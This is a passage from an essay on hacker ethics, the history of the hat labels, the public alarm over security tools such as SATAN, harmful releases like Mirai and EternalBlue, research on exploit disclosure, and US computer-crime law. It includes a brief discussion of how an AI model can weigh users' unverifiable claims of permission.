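Spafford also answered the most common excuses. To hackers who said they were exposing weak security, he replied that nobody needs to set fire to a shopping center to report a fire hazard. His main example was Robert Morris, whose Internet Worm spread to thousands of computers in November 1988. Some people defended Morris for drawing attention to flaws that administrators would otherwise have ignored, but a month before the worm he had reported a bug in a file-transfer program, and an official fix was available within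 weeks. To those who said they were only using idle machines, Spafford replied that owners keep spare capacity for sudden surges in their own work.

Denning reported that the hackers mostly objected to the comparison with burglary. They argued that a burglar takes things that are often irreplaceable and breaks others on the way in, whereas a hacker copies information and tries to damage nothing. They also blamed careless administrators, saying that well-chosen passwords and settings would keep most hackers out. One said he got into 10–15% of the systems he tried, spending no more than an hour on each. They attributed much of the fear of hackers to media distortion.

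These are reasonable answers to the charge of theft, but they don't address the work of checking the machine after an intrusion. Even a careless administrator has to do that work, and so do the people whose files are on the machine. The hackers' own rules made it harder, since the administrator had to look for altered records and hidden entrances left by people who considered themselves harmless. Intrusions also do harm that checking can't undo. The essay *Computer Hacking and Ethics* compares the intruder who is only looking around with a joyrider who returns the car, and argues that both ignore the victim's fear and loss of a sense of safety.

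Spafford was less convincing about education. He claimed that breaking into a computer and looking at the files had almost nothing to do with learning computer science, just as joyriding doesn't teach mechanical engineering. But Denning found that many hackers knew a lot about networks, operating systems and cryptography. They also had few other places to learn these subjects. One student's high school offered only elementary programming, and Hans Huebner, a German hacker known as Pengo, said he had been too poor to buy a computer and too impatient to wait for university.

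The best reply to Spafford came from Brian Harvey, a teacher who installed a powerful shared computer at a public high school in Massachusetts and let the students help run it between 1979 and 1982. According to Harvey, students who could steal passwords were discouraged from doing so because they wanted their classmates to trust them with full control of the system. He compared this to karate, where teachers teach a dangerous skill along with the discipline to use it well. This is the experience of one school, described by the person who ran the program, but it suggests that curious students need a real system to explore much more than they need access to someone else's.

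Spafford's objection applies only to entering other people's systems, the fourth step on the ladder of exploration. It gives no reason to stop people from learning how break-ins work or from attacking their own computers, though Spafford had separate worries about publishing detailed attack code.

### Where the norms failed

Hackers had little power to enforce their rules. Mizrach found that the main penalty for breaking them was ostracism, which works only on people who want to stay in the group. Because informing on other hackers was among the worst offenses, a hacker who saw another cause serious harm was not supposed to tell anyone who could stop it.

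*The Digital Underground*, part of Bruce Sterling's history of the period, describes a 16-year-old in Indiana who called himself Fry Guy after using a McDonald's manager's login to give raises to friends who worked there. Nobody caught him, and he moved on to credit card fraud. Along the way he met a member of the Legion of Doom, the group in whose name The Mentor had published the rules for beginners. Tampering with a payroll and stealing from card holders violated almost every version of the hacker ethic, but he could still meet experienced hackers and learn from the same networks.

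The rules were also vague on important points. Hackers said they would do no harm, but they decided for themselves what counted as harm, and Mizrach points out that most of them considered pranks harmless even when the victims lost time or work. They defended privacy while collecting other people's passwords. A rule against deliberate damage didn't cover accidents, which are how beginners are most likely to cause damage.

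Hackers judged people by skill instead of credentials, but this test also kept many people out and could be just as discouraging to outsiders. Acquiring skill took time and a computer, and the people judging it were already insiders. None of the stars among MIT's early hackers were women. Hack Curio's *Can you jam with the console cowboys in cyberspace?* describes a scene in the children's television series *Ghostwriter* in which a hacker named Erica praises a world where "curiosity and imagination equals power" while edging out a newcomer named Tina. Erica's speech paraphrases The Mentor's manifesto.

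### How hackers became professionals

During the 1990s, some underground hackers persuaded companies and governments to trust them. Matt Goerzen and Gabriella Coleman's report *Wearing Many Hats*, based on dozens of interviews and on archives from the period, attributes this to hackers publishing the vulnerabilities they found and setting out to change their public image.

Publishing gave strangers a way to judge hackers. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of their report, describes Bugtraq, a mailing list that Scott Chasin started in 1993 for discussing security flaws. Hackers posted there alongside people writing from NASA and university addresses. A good analysis was useful whoever had written it, so readers could apply the old hacker principle of judging people by their hacking, and these readers could offer the hackers jobs. Some hackers began using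 their real names to take credit for their work.

The most influential group was the L0pht, in Boston. Software companies often dismissed reported flaws as merely theoretical, and the L0pht promised to show that they could be exploited in practice. It released a program that recovered passwords from Windows computers. The stated purpose was to help administrators whose users had forgotten their passwords, but the program also made it hard to deny that Windows protected passwords badly.

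Peiter Zatko, the L0pht member known as Mudge, met with executives and elected officials. Goerzen and Coleman write in *Hacking Security* that he and others promoted the idea of "white-hat" and "grey-hat" hackers, who looked for weaknesses so that people could fix them before malicious "black-hat" hackers arrived. The labels were partly a publicity campaign; *Security by Spectacle*, a 2021 talk announcement from the Berkman Klein Center, says these hackers won legitimacy by popularizing the term "gray hat", courting journalists, releasing sensational tools and publicly criticizing Microsoft. A member of the Cult of the Dead Cow, another hacker group, said they would "let the public determine which one of us looks better in black" after Microsoft attacked the group over one of those tools in 1998.

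The campaign took years to work. In July 1997, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's most vocal critics. One critic called the dinner a good first effort, but Mudge said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. On May 19, 1998, seven members of the L0pht testified before the US Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions* calls the testimony a turning point in national awareness of computer security. The hackers wore suits but used their handles, and the audience laughed when the chairman, Fred Thompson, introduced Space Rogue and Brian Oblivion.

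In 2000 the L0pht merged with @stake, a new security company that advertised the hackers on its staff. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company hired several of its former critics. One was Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake and who started BlueHat, a Microsoft conference for hackers.

Goerzen and Coleman argue that this groundwork led companies and the government to treat hackers as credible experts when demand for security grew. That is plausible, although the dotcom boom and the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have created many jobs anyway. The security engineer Adam Shostack, who was there for much of this history, wrote in *Wearing Many Hats* on the Shostack + Friends Blog that Goerzen and Coleman had captured it very well. His one correction was that activists were already worried about surveillance in the 1990s, while the report treats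 it as a later concern. Both accounts come largely from people who benefited from the change, or at least stayed close to it.

White hats had gained the trust of Microsoft and the Senate, but other hackers thought they had sold out, and some of the people who had taught them saw them as traitors. In the early 2000s, some of these critics formed a loose movement called anti-security. Many of its members argued that only underground hackers should know how to exploit vulnerabilities, which contradicted the old hacker belief in free information. As the security industry kept growing, some urged their peers to break into white hats' computers under the name "pr0j4kt m4yh3m". They succeeded so often that security professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

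### What the hat labels combine

People have used the white, gray and black hats to answer three separate questions, although the labels look like a single scale from good to bad. The first is what the hacker wanted. The second is whether someone entitled to allow the test agreed to it. The third is whether the hacker reported the flaw, published it, sold it, used it or kept quiet about it. Definitions of the white hat differ because they rely on different questions.

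| Source | What makes someone a white hat | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw | Alerting the vendor to a vulnerability | The finding |
| Falk | Typically, being hired to protect the system | Permission |
| CentOS | Usually, testing one's own or a client's systems | Permission |
| Dark Reading | Breaking in to reveal flaws and help eliminate them | Motive |

Ryan Shaw's *Which Hat Is DilDog Wearing?* (2000), a paper about a member of the L0pht, takes its definition from a dictionary of new words. CentOS's *Attackers and Vulnerabilities*, part of a guide to Linux security, uses a hat's shade to indicate the hacker's intent, but then describes white hats mainly by whose systems they test.

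These differences change how real conduct is judged. The Jargon File describes a hacker who breaks in uninvited and then tells the operator how to close the hole. Dark Reading's *A Hacker by Any Other Name* would class this person as a white hat, because it reserves "gray hat" for white hats who occasionally do something malicious. Courtney Falk's *Gray Hat Hacking* (2004) would class the same person as a gray hat, and it argues that gray hats are morally a kind of black hat. Some of Falk's reasons are weak, such as the claim that gray hats wrong administrators by doing the administrators' duties for them. A better reason is that hackers who secure other people's systems uninvited would probably object if everyone did the same to theirs.

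Three actual cases show how the answers can come apart.

A writer in Datamation warned a salesman that students could break the encryption on his company's network equipment during class. The writer then took a laptop to the back of a classroom, recorded two hours of traffic, cracked the encryption with a free program and sent the vendor the decoded data. The writer meant to help and was right to report the finding to the vendor, but admitted that the traffic might have contained other people's sensitive data. The vendor's interest in better encryption did not amount to consent from those people. The writer wondered whether this was white, gray or black hat hacking, and the answer depends on whether permission matters more than the result.

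**The L0pht's password program.** Anyone could use their own computer to study how Windows stored passwords, so the research didn't require a break-in. The controversy was over the L0pht's decision to give the program to administrators and intruders alike. The group's members wanted to help administrators, embarrass Microsoft and make a name for themselves.

One of the hackers Denning interviewed had found a privileged account with no password. He wanted to tell someone responsible, but expected them to "run screaming" to the Secret Service or the FBI. He had no permission, though the motive he described was harmless. He could have told the owner if there had been a safe way to do it.

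That last hacker's position shows that what people do with a finding depends partly on what others let them do. Denning asked several hackers whether they would leave a "calling card" with their name, phone number and method on systems they entered, if the owners promised to recognize them instead of prosecuting them. Most were interested. Denning expected malicious hackers to leave no card, so the offer would have distinguished hackers by their actions rather than their claims about themselves. Disclosure rules and bug bounties later put a similar idea into practice.

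### What an outsider can observe

Motive is the hardest of the three to observe. After the Internet Worm, experts could examine the program, but their explanations still ranged from a simple accident to the actions of a sociopath. Falk makes Spafford's point about intruders in terms of hats, writing that an administrator cannot know whether a gray hat is a black hat in disguise.

Permission is different because it leaves evidence. There may be a contract, and the owner of a system usually knows whether anyone agreed to a test. So Spafford's administrator can be certain that the visitor had no right to be there but unsure of everything else about the visit. But an AI model usually has only the user's word that permission was given, as with the router address pasted into a chat window.

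| | Owner of the system | AI model reading a request |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Can only infer it | Can only infer it |
| Permission | Usually knows | Sees only the user's claim |
| What happens to the finding | May learn of it afterward | It usually hasn't happened yet |

What a hacker does with a finding is often the easiest part for outsiders to judge, but only after the fact. The L0pht earned its reputation by publishing its work for years, and Bugtraq's readers could look back at what a person had posted. A model that sees only one conversation has no such record. A request for help writing a report to a vendor may be a hint that the user plans to disclose the finding, but a malicious user could ask for that too.

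A guardrail that tries to tell white hats from black hats will therefore rely mostly on claims it can't check. That is another reason to judge the request before the person, and to ask for evidence of permission when someone wants to get into a particular system that may not be theirs. The hackers' example suggests not demanding credentials for learning or for experiments on one's own equipment, since a twelve-year-old at MIT had none. The hackers also showed that a good teacher can welcome beginners and still decline to answer some questions. But experienced hackers often knew the people they taught and could shun those who behaved badly, while a model may teach the same skills to strangers who have never been taught the norms.

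## Public alarm over scanners and other hacking tools

Some hackers won the trust of Microsoft and the Senate partly by releasing tools, but the same tools frightened other people. In April 1995 newspapers compared a free network scanner called SATAN to automatic rifles and rocket launchers, and one of its authors lost his job. Few people remember SATAN now, and companies routinely scan their own networks with more powerful programs. But in 2017 somebody leaked an NSA exploit, and within three months other people had used it to disrupt hospitals and shipping terminals. Both times, people had good reason to expect attackers to use the tool. It would help to know how anyone could have told the cases apart beforehand.

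### A test for moral panic

Sociologists call public alarm that is out of proportion to the harm a moral panic. The term became known through Stanley Cohen's 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, about the British reaction to two teenage groups, the Mods and the Rockers, and their disturbances at seaside towns. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features that researchers usually look for:

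1. **Concern.** Some event or conduct makes people anxious.
2. **Hostility.** People portray those responsible as villains, or "folk devils".
3. **Consensus.** The condemnation is broad and unified.
4. **Disproportion.** People exaggerate how common the conduct is or how much danger it poses.
5. **Volatility.** The alarm arrives suddenly and can vanish just as fast.

Garland adds two more. Moral panics involve soul-searching about values, and people treat the conduct as a symptom of some wider decline.

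Disproportion is the most disputed of the five features. Some critics argue that nobody can measure it, which would make "moral panic" little more than an insult. Goode, who helped draw up the list, replies that researchers can. With hacking tools, we can at least compare the fear with the break-ins that followed. But a low number of break-ins wouldn't prove that the fear was disproportionate, because it may have been reasonable on the evidence available, or the alarm may have prevented break-ins by getting people to fix their computers. Garland also warns that what looks like panic may be a rational reaction to a real problem. The features are therefore more useful for examining an alarm than for dismissing it.

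### What SATAN did

Dan Farmer, one of SATAN's two authors, learned to write security tools under Eugene Spafford, the professor who rejected the idea of a harmless break-in. In Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014), Farmer recalls needing one more course to graduate from Purdue and persuading Spafford to let him write a program that tested computers for weaknesses. He later worked at the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) and then at Sun Microsystems, where he could legitimately attack thousands of machines. Over one winter holiday, with permission, he broke into the workstations of Sun's chief executive and all but one of its 50 vice presidents.

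In 1993 Farmer and Wietse Venema, a Dutch programmer, published a paper on securing a site by breaking into it. They mentioned that they were also writing a scanner, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. Venema described its levels of scanning in a message that Dietz (1995) passed on to other administrators in *Summary*. A light scan identified the type of computer at an address. An intermediate scan identified its manufacturer and the services it offered. An advanced scan checked whether important access controls were missing or defective. Venema listed a fourth level, breaking in, as "not implemented".

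SATAN could discover that a computer shared its files with any machine that requested them, but it didn't take the files. It explained each problem it found and how to fix it. Used on a stranger's network, it stayed on the third step of the ladder of exploration, though near the top of that step. *What SATAN Is* (1995) acknowledged that the tool was "a two-edged sword". It also said that intruders already had much more capable tools, and that SATAN's creators had such tools too but did not intend to give them away.

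They released SATAN in stages. Selected expert sites were to get it on February 24, 1995, and selected major sites on March 15, when the public would get only the documentation. Everyone would get the program on April 5. Administrators therefore had three weeks to read which weaknesses SATAN looked for and fix them. Earlier versions may have leaked, however. Christopher Klaus, who had written a rival program called Internet Security Scanner (ISS), said they had been available in the underground for some time. He saw no reason for controversy, since ISS had been on the internet for two years.

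### The alarm of 1995

The day before SATAN's public release, *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted an industry newspaper that compared the plan to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer and Venema's site kept a page of such remarks, *Quotes about SATAN*. It credits the *Los Angeles Times* with comparing the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old, and the San Jose *Mercury* with comparing it to stocking libraries with rocket launchers for anyone to try out on somebody. Farmer and Venema had good reason to collect the silliest examples, so the page is poor evidence of typical coverage.

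Brown's article also made a much better argument. All the flaws SATAN looked for were already public, but the information was scattered, and in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find it. SATAN gave it to anyone who could run the program.

CERT had the same worry. Its April 3 advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (CERT Coordination Center, 1995), drew on a review of a test version. In the text as later updated, CERT said that an easy, widely available way to find old flaws increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them. It expected people to modify SATAN, perhaps adding code to break in. It also warned that honest users could scan strangers' systems by accident, because the program could move on to machines it had not been told to examine. It advised administrators to fix the listed flaws and check their systems with existing tools,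 including ISS and Farmer's earlier program.

By then Farmer was in charge of security at Silicon Graphics, a computer maker. He says he had told his boss about SATAN and its possibly provocative name before he was hired. Shortly before the release, a vice president and some lawyers told him he could release it only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop it or leave. He left, and later returned to Sun. Brown reported that Farmer was fired, wrote that he looked like a heavy metal guitarist, and quoted an unnamed "prominent Internet figure" who thought "the little bastard ought to be shot".

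SATAN met with obvious concern and hostility, but reactions were mixed. Universities and response teams treated it as a risk to manage, and some looked forward to using it. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that the University of Pennsylvania would scan its own network early on release day to get ahead of intruders. A university administrator said Penn had been looking for an economical tool of this kind. The alarm was also volatile, and within days Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported that many security experts were praising the program.

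### Whether break-ins followed

People downloaded tens of thousands of copies of SATAN in two days, but according to Time no wave of attacks had come by the end of the week. Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories told the magazine that intruders already had such tools and that defenders found them much harder to get. Time also suggested that no wave had come because most hackers didn't own the powerful Unix machines SATAN needed.

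A week is too short to settle the matter, but over the whole of 1995 the CERT Coordination Center counted 2,412 incidents, 3% more than the 2,341 it counted in 1994. The count had risen by 75% between 1993 and 1994. CERT attributed the slowdown partly to changes in reporting, since more sites were dealing with intruders themselves or turning to other response teams. Its staff had also become better at recognizing when several reports belonged to one large incident. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, reconstructed the incidents from CERT's records and found that their number fell slightly between 1994 and 1995.

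These figures include only attacks that victims noticed and chose to report, a weakness that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) point out in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* Given the figures, the feared catastrophe is very unlikely, but a moderate increase in attacks could have gone unrecorded.

CERT's staff also did not note tools systematically. SATAN appears in the records of 21 of Howard's 4,299 incidents and ISS in 93, but the true numbers could be much higher. Howard's earliest SATAN incident dates from September 1994, which fits Klaus's claim about early copies.

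CERT's bulletins contain some evidence on the other side. In July 1995, three months after SATAN's release, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (1995) reported a large increase in attacks on NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. Many succeeded, and programs that automated them had become widespread. SATAN checked for weaknesses in NFS, so it could have helped intruders choose their targets, but CERT did not mention SATAN or give any cause for the increase.

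CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:02* (September 1995) did blame ISS by name, reporting that intruders had taken complete control of many systems by using what they learned from ISS scans. So the clearest harm from a scanner in 1995 came from ISS, which had been public for two years without nearly as much uproar.

CERT's response to these break-ins illustrates how scanners became routine. In November, CERT Coordination Center's *CERT Summary CS-95:03* (1995) said reports of intruders using ISS were still arriving several times a week. The same paragraph suggested that administrators consider running ISS on their own sites and told them where to download it. Klaus built a company around the scanner, and IBM bought the company in 2006.

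The alarm over SATAN may have done some good. Many networks in 1995 had inexperienced administrators, and frightening headlines probably led some of them to install fixes they had ignored. If so, the lack of a wave of attacks doesn't prove there was no danger. It does count against comparing SATAN to a weapon, because administrators could use SATAN to make their own networks more secure, whereas a rifle can't make a house bulletproof. SATAN did open one new hole, on the computers of the people running it. CERT Coordination Center's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that version 1.0 could disclose a password, a flaw fixed in version 1.1.

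### WarGames, a telephone document and a toy dolphin

The film *WarGames* came out in June 1983. Its teenage hero has his computer dial one telephone number after another to find a games company, but he reaches a military computer instead and nearly starts a nuclear war. That summer the FBI identified a group of young people in Milwaukee, known as the 414s after their area code. They had broken into dozens of computers, including machines at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. Newspapers and members of Congress immediately connected the two stories, and a House committee watched part of the film before hearing from one of the 414s, who was 17.

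The fear that teenagers could enter important computers was sound, because the 414s had often got in with default passwords that the owners had never changed. The nuclear part of the fear was far-fetched, and the 414s had done little damage. President Reagan, who had seen *WarGames*, asked his most senior general whether such a thing could really happen. A week later the general reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. The film fits Garland's idea of a symptom well, because people expressed their worries about a whole generation and about machines in charge of weapons through a story about one boy.

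The Neidorf case of 1990 was a much clearer overreaction. Craig Neidorf, a student, helped edit *Phrack*, the magazine that had published The Mentor's manifesto. A hacker had copied a document about the administration of 911 emergency lines from BellSouth, a telephone company, and Neidorf published an edited version. Federal prosecutors charged him with fraud and treated the text as a danger to the emergency service. BellSouth valued the document at $79,449, which included the cost of the computer used to type it. The prosecutors dropped the case mid-trial, after the defense showed that anyone could order similar information from the telephone industry for about $13. Dorothy Denning, who had interviewed hackers about their ethics, helped with the defense, which cost about $100,000.

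Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further than SATAN. It is a free collection of working exploits with tools for building more, so it provides the fourth level that Farmer and Venema left out. Attackers have used it ever since, but it also became a standard tool for penetration testers and teachers. Releasing a tool that contains exploits therefore isn't necessarily a mistake.

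In February 2024 Canada's government announced that it would ban the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized gadget that can read and replay simple radio signals. Ministers blamed such devices for a rise in car thefts. The thefts were a serious problem, but the alarm about the Flipper Zero was disproportionate. The keys of modern cars usually send a different code each time, so replaying an old one doesn't work, and professional thieves were using more specialized equipment. After security researchers protested, the government said it would restrict such devices to legitimate users instead.

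### When a release did feed harm

Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It scanned the internet for them and tried about sixty factory usernames and passwords. Each captured device then searched for more, and the operators could order all of them to flood a website with traffic. Mirai's creators did this to the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs in September 2016. At the end of that month, one of them posted the source code on a hacker forum, apparently to make it harder for investigators to trace the program to its creators.

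Other people quickly built their own versions. In October, attackers used devices infected with Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. In November, another version tried to infect home routers in Germany and knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. Mirai was already dangerous before the release, but publication gave a complete attack to many people who could not have written one. Publication did little for the cameras' owners, most of whom did not know that their camera had a password, and some devices gave them no practical way to change it.

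EternalBlue was an exploit the NSA developed for a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker run code on a vulnerable computer over the network without a password or any action by the user. Microsoft issued a fix on March 14, 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. On May 12 the ransomware WannaCry used it to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. In June an attack called NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to Russia's military, combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords. It shut down the shipping company Maersk, among others, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

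The fix for EternalBlue had been available for two months when WannaCry struck. Many organizations had not installed it, even though the news of an NSA exploit was about as strong a warning as they could have received. This weakens the argument that releasing hacking tools is justified because publicity makes everyone patch.

### Studies of whether publication raises attacks

Individual cases can support either side, so some researchers have tried to count attacks. Arora and colleagues start from a simple model of an attacker's profit. An attacker who launches *k* attacks can expect to gain

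*ρkn*(1 − *θ*) − *C* − *ck*

where *ρ* is the value of one successful attack, *n* is the share of users whose systems have the flaw, *θ* is the share that have patched it, *C* is the cost of getting an exploit and *c* is the cost of each attack.

Suppose a successful attack is worth $10, 20% of systems have the flaw and half of those are patched. One attack in ten then works, so each attack brings in $1 on average. If each attack costs 10 cents to launch and the attacker can launch 1,000, attacking is profitable as long as the exploit costs less than $900. Publishing a working exploit cuts that cost to almost nothing and brings in attackers who couldn't afford it before. But if publication also gets 99% of the vulnerable systems patched, each attack brings in only 2 cents, which is less than it costs to launch, even with a free exploit. The model doesn't determine which effect will be larger,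 so Arora and colleagues looked at data.

The study used 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, and counted attempts to exploit 328 vulnerabilities in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until someone published it, then fell rapidly. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while patching a secret flaw caused a temporary spike. One likely reason is that attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. These results suggest that publishing a flaw need not increase attacks for long, but 14 decoys from over twenty years ago are a weak basis for a general rule, and decoys can't capture attacks aimed at a particular organization.

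Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) is less favorable to publication. The study compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked defenders. The total number of attacks did not change.

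The most direct figures on tools come from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm working with Kenna Security, which sells help with managing vulnerabilities. *Prioritization to Prediction*, the first report of a series, found that 23% of published vulnerabilities had exploit code and 2% were observed under attack. Attacks were seven times as likely when exploit code existed. That works out to attacks on about 6% of the flaws with exploit code and under 1% of the others. Published code was a strong warning sign, but most flaws that had it had no recorded attacks.

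Part of that sevenfold difference probably arises because people prefer to write exploits for flaws worth attacking. The report also found that detected attacks jumped fivefold when exploit code came out, but some of that increase may come from better detection, since defenders can use the code to learn what an attack looks like and notice attacks they had been missing.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when exploits were released before patches, and concluded that such releases harm defenders. The sixth volume had put the difference at 47 days, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both volumes found earlier exploitation. The harm also depends on how fast organizations patch. The Cyentia Institute found that they fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities in about 22 days but took roughly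 900 days to do so for Linux and SAP.

Once exploit code is public, attackers can be much quicker than that. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that honeypots recorded attacks on a Fortinet security product within six days of the code's release.

Publishing a working exploit before a fix exists probably helps attackers, mainly by letting them start sooner. The evidence is much weaker against disclosing that a flaw exists, or releasing a tool that finds flaws people can already fix.

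### The argument over publishing offensive tools

Security professionals still disagree about whether to publish attack tools. Patrick Fussell, who leads a team at IBM that simulates attacks on clients, describes both sides in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. One side argues that publication makes attacks easier for people who could not have developed the tools themselves. Government-backed attackers used Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords from Windows computers, almost immediately after its release. The other side replies that defenders need to practice with the same tools, and that capable attackers will find the techniques anyway and keep them secret.

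Both claims are true, but the first is about novices and the second is about experts. Whether releasing a tool does more harm than good therefore depends on how many novices it equips and whether defenders can use it first.

Fussell used to think that sharing among professionals usually did more good than harm. He is less sure now, because AI developers can train models on public blog posts, code and talks. A few years ago, someone who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, fix failures and practice, which gave defenders time to respond. Now a person with patience and "a half decent model" can build attacks that once took years of experience. Fussell expects the most advanced work to move into private groups, and already sees signs of this in conference talks that leave out the code.

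Fussell offers no measurements, and it is hard to know how much difference withholding would make. Models that find new flaws on their own, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did in Chrome, depend less on new blog posts. Withholding also can't restore all of the delay he describes, because the older material is already public. The effect on beginners is easier to predict. Fussell concedes that newcomers would find it harder to enter the field, because a search would no longer turn up the most valuable knowledge. The anti-security movement of the early 2000s also wanted to keep exploits within a small circle. Its circle, the underground, and Fussell's, the profession, would both exclude a curious teenager.

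### What separated sound fears from overblown ones

The five features of a moral panic mostly describe the people who are alarmed. Hostility to Farmer's hair and SATAN's name had nothing to do with what the program could do, and a sudden fear can still be justified. To judge the danger, people would have had to examine the tool and the computers it could be used against.

| Release | What attackers gained | What defenders could do |
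|---|---|---|
| The 911 document | Almost nothing they couldn't buy | Very little was needed |
| SATAN | An easy way to find known flaws | Run it first and apply known fixes |
| Flipper Zero | A handy gadget, of little use against modern cars | Use keys with changing codes |
| Metasploit | Working exploits in one package | Test their own systems and patch them |
| Mirai's source code | A complete attack that spread by itself | Little, since most owners didn't know they were at risk |
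| EternalBlue | A way into very many computers without a password | Install a fix that many had ignored |

The most useful way to judge a release is by what it added to what attackers already had. By this measure, the charge against Neidorf was absurd and the fear of EternalBlue was justified. Anthropic applied the same test when it compared Fable 5 with weaker models after the US government's export controls of June 2026. A release can help some attackers more than others. SATAN gave experts nothing new but saved novices some work, so CERT's measured concern was reasonable, though the talk of rocket launchers was not.

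How much of the attack a tool leaves to the user also matters. After a SATAN scan or a port scan, the user still had to do nearly all of it. Mirai and WannaCry carried out the whole attack automatically, thousands of times over, so a few reckless people could cause worldwide damage. Metasploit falls in between, because it supplies the exploit but a person normally chooses the target.

Finally, a release does less harm when defenders can act on it quickly, but people tend to overestimate how quickly defenders will act. Farmer and Venema gave administrators three weeks' notice and instructions for each repair, yet intruders were still using ISS to get into unrepaired systems that autumn.

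## Where the law separated looking from breaking in

CERT could recommend ISS to administrators even while intruders were using it, because CERT didn't have to decide whether any particular person had done wrong. Prosecutors and judges do have to decide that, and under the computer-crime laws that most countries have passed since the 1980s, they mainly consider whether the person's access to a computer was unauthorized and whether it caused damage.

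### The two questions in American law

The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed a forerunner in 1984, the year after *WarGames*, to protect government and bank computers, and broadened it in 1986 and several times afterward. The Act now covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly everything connected to the internet, including a home router.

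The offenses most relevant to security exploration combine the two questions in different ways.

| Offense | Is unauthorized access necessary? | Is damage necessary? | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Yes | No | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or to further another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| Breaking in and causing damage and loss | Yes | Yes, even if accidental | 1 year |
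| Breaking in and recklessly causing damage | Yes | Yes | 5 years if the harm is serious |
| Sending code or commands that deliberately cause damage | No | Yes | 10 years if the harm is serious |

Damage means corrupting data, software or a computer system, or making any of them unavailable. A person who gets into a neighbor's router and copies the passwords has committed the first offense. They have damaged nothing, because the passwords are unchanged and still work. A person who floods the router with traffic until it stops working may have committed the last offense without getting in. The Act also punishes attempts.

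On the ladder of exploration, unauthorized access begins when someone enters another person's system, and damage comes on the fifth step. Scanning from outside comes before both, unless a request to connect already counts as access. The Act doesn't define "access" or "authorization", so courts have had to decide what they mean.

### Moulton v. VC3

Scott Moulton had a contract to maintain the emergency 911 system of Cherokee County, Georgia. In December 1999, while connecting the 911 center to a local police department, he worried that the new link would expose the 911 system to attack. He scanned the connected networks to see what was on them, and the scan reached a web server belonging to VC3, a competing contractor. He also ran a throughput test, which sends data across a network to measure its speed.

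A VC3 administrator noticed the scan and emailed Moulton to ask for an explanation. According to The Register's December 2000 report *Port scans are legal*, Moulton immediately stopped the scan and replied that he worked for the 911 center and was testing security. VC3 asked the county and the police department whether they had authorized this, and they had not. Moulton lost his contract. Several weeks later the Georgia Bureau of Investigation arrested him for attempted computer trespass, a state crime.

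In February 2000 Moulton sued VC3 in federal court for defamation, and VC3 countersued under the CFAA and Georgia's computer-crime law. At the time, the CFAA counted an impairment as damage only if it caused at least $5,000 in losses or certain other harms, such as a threat to public health or safety. VC3 acknowledged that the scan had done no direct harm. Its lawyer argued that a good service provider has to spend time verifying that an attack caused no significant problem, and that this time counted as damage. Spafford had made the same point about the intruder who was "just looking", and VC3 was now using it to claim money.

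Judge Thomas Thrash rejected VC3's claim in November 2000. The investigation had cost VC3 something, but that cost did not count as an impairment of the network, and no program or information had ever been unavailable. Samson's *Scott Moulton and Network Installation Computer Services, Inc. v. VC3* recounts that Thrash found any slowdown from the tests "negligible at best". The public-safety argument failed because the tests had not given Moulton access to VC3's network or put its data in jeopardy. Thrash also dismissed Moulton's defamation claims, so neither side won any money. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer who defended hackers, said the ruling stopped companies from creating damages by investigating conduct that was otherwise not a crime.

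That seems right for a scan, even for someone who agrees with Spafford about break-ins. Unlike a break-in, a scan ordinarily changes nothing, and Nmap's legal guide notes that strangers scan every machine on the internet so regularly that most administrators ignore the scans.

The ruling was narrower than The Register's headline suggested. Thrash had decided a civil claim, and Moulton still faced the criminal charge. In June 2001 Moulton wrote in *nmap illegal to use?*, a discussion on Nmap's mailing list, that defending himself was "EXTREMELY costly". Prosecutors eventually dropped the charge, but by then his legal bills had reached six figures. Moulton was a professional who could explain why he had run the scan and had a contract for part of the network. A curious teenager would have had neither, and probably couldn't have paid the lawyers.

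The ruling also did little to settle what counts as access. The same discussion quotes Ethan Preston, who argued in a law journal that port scans probably do access computers under many state laws. Preston thought some of those laws could also cover a ping, a message used to check whether a machine is connected. On this reading, the internet can function only because prosecutors choose not to charge most of its users.

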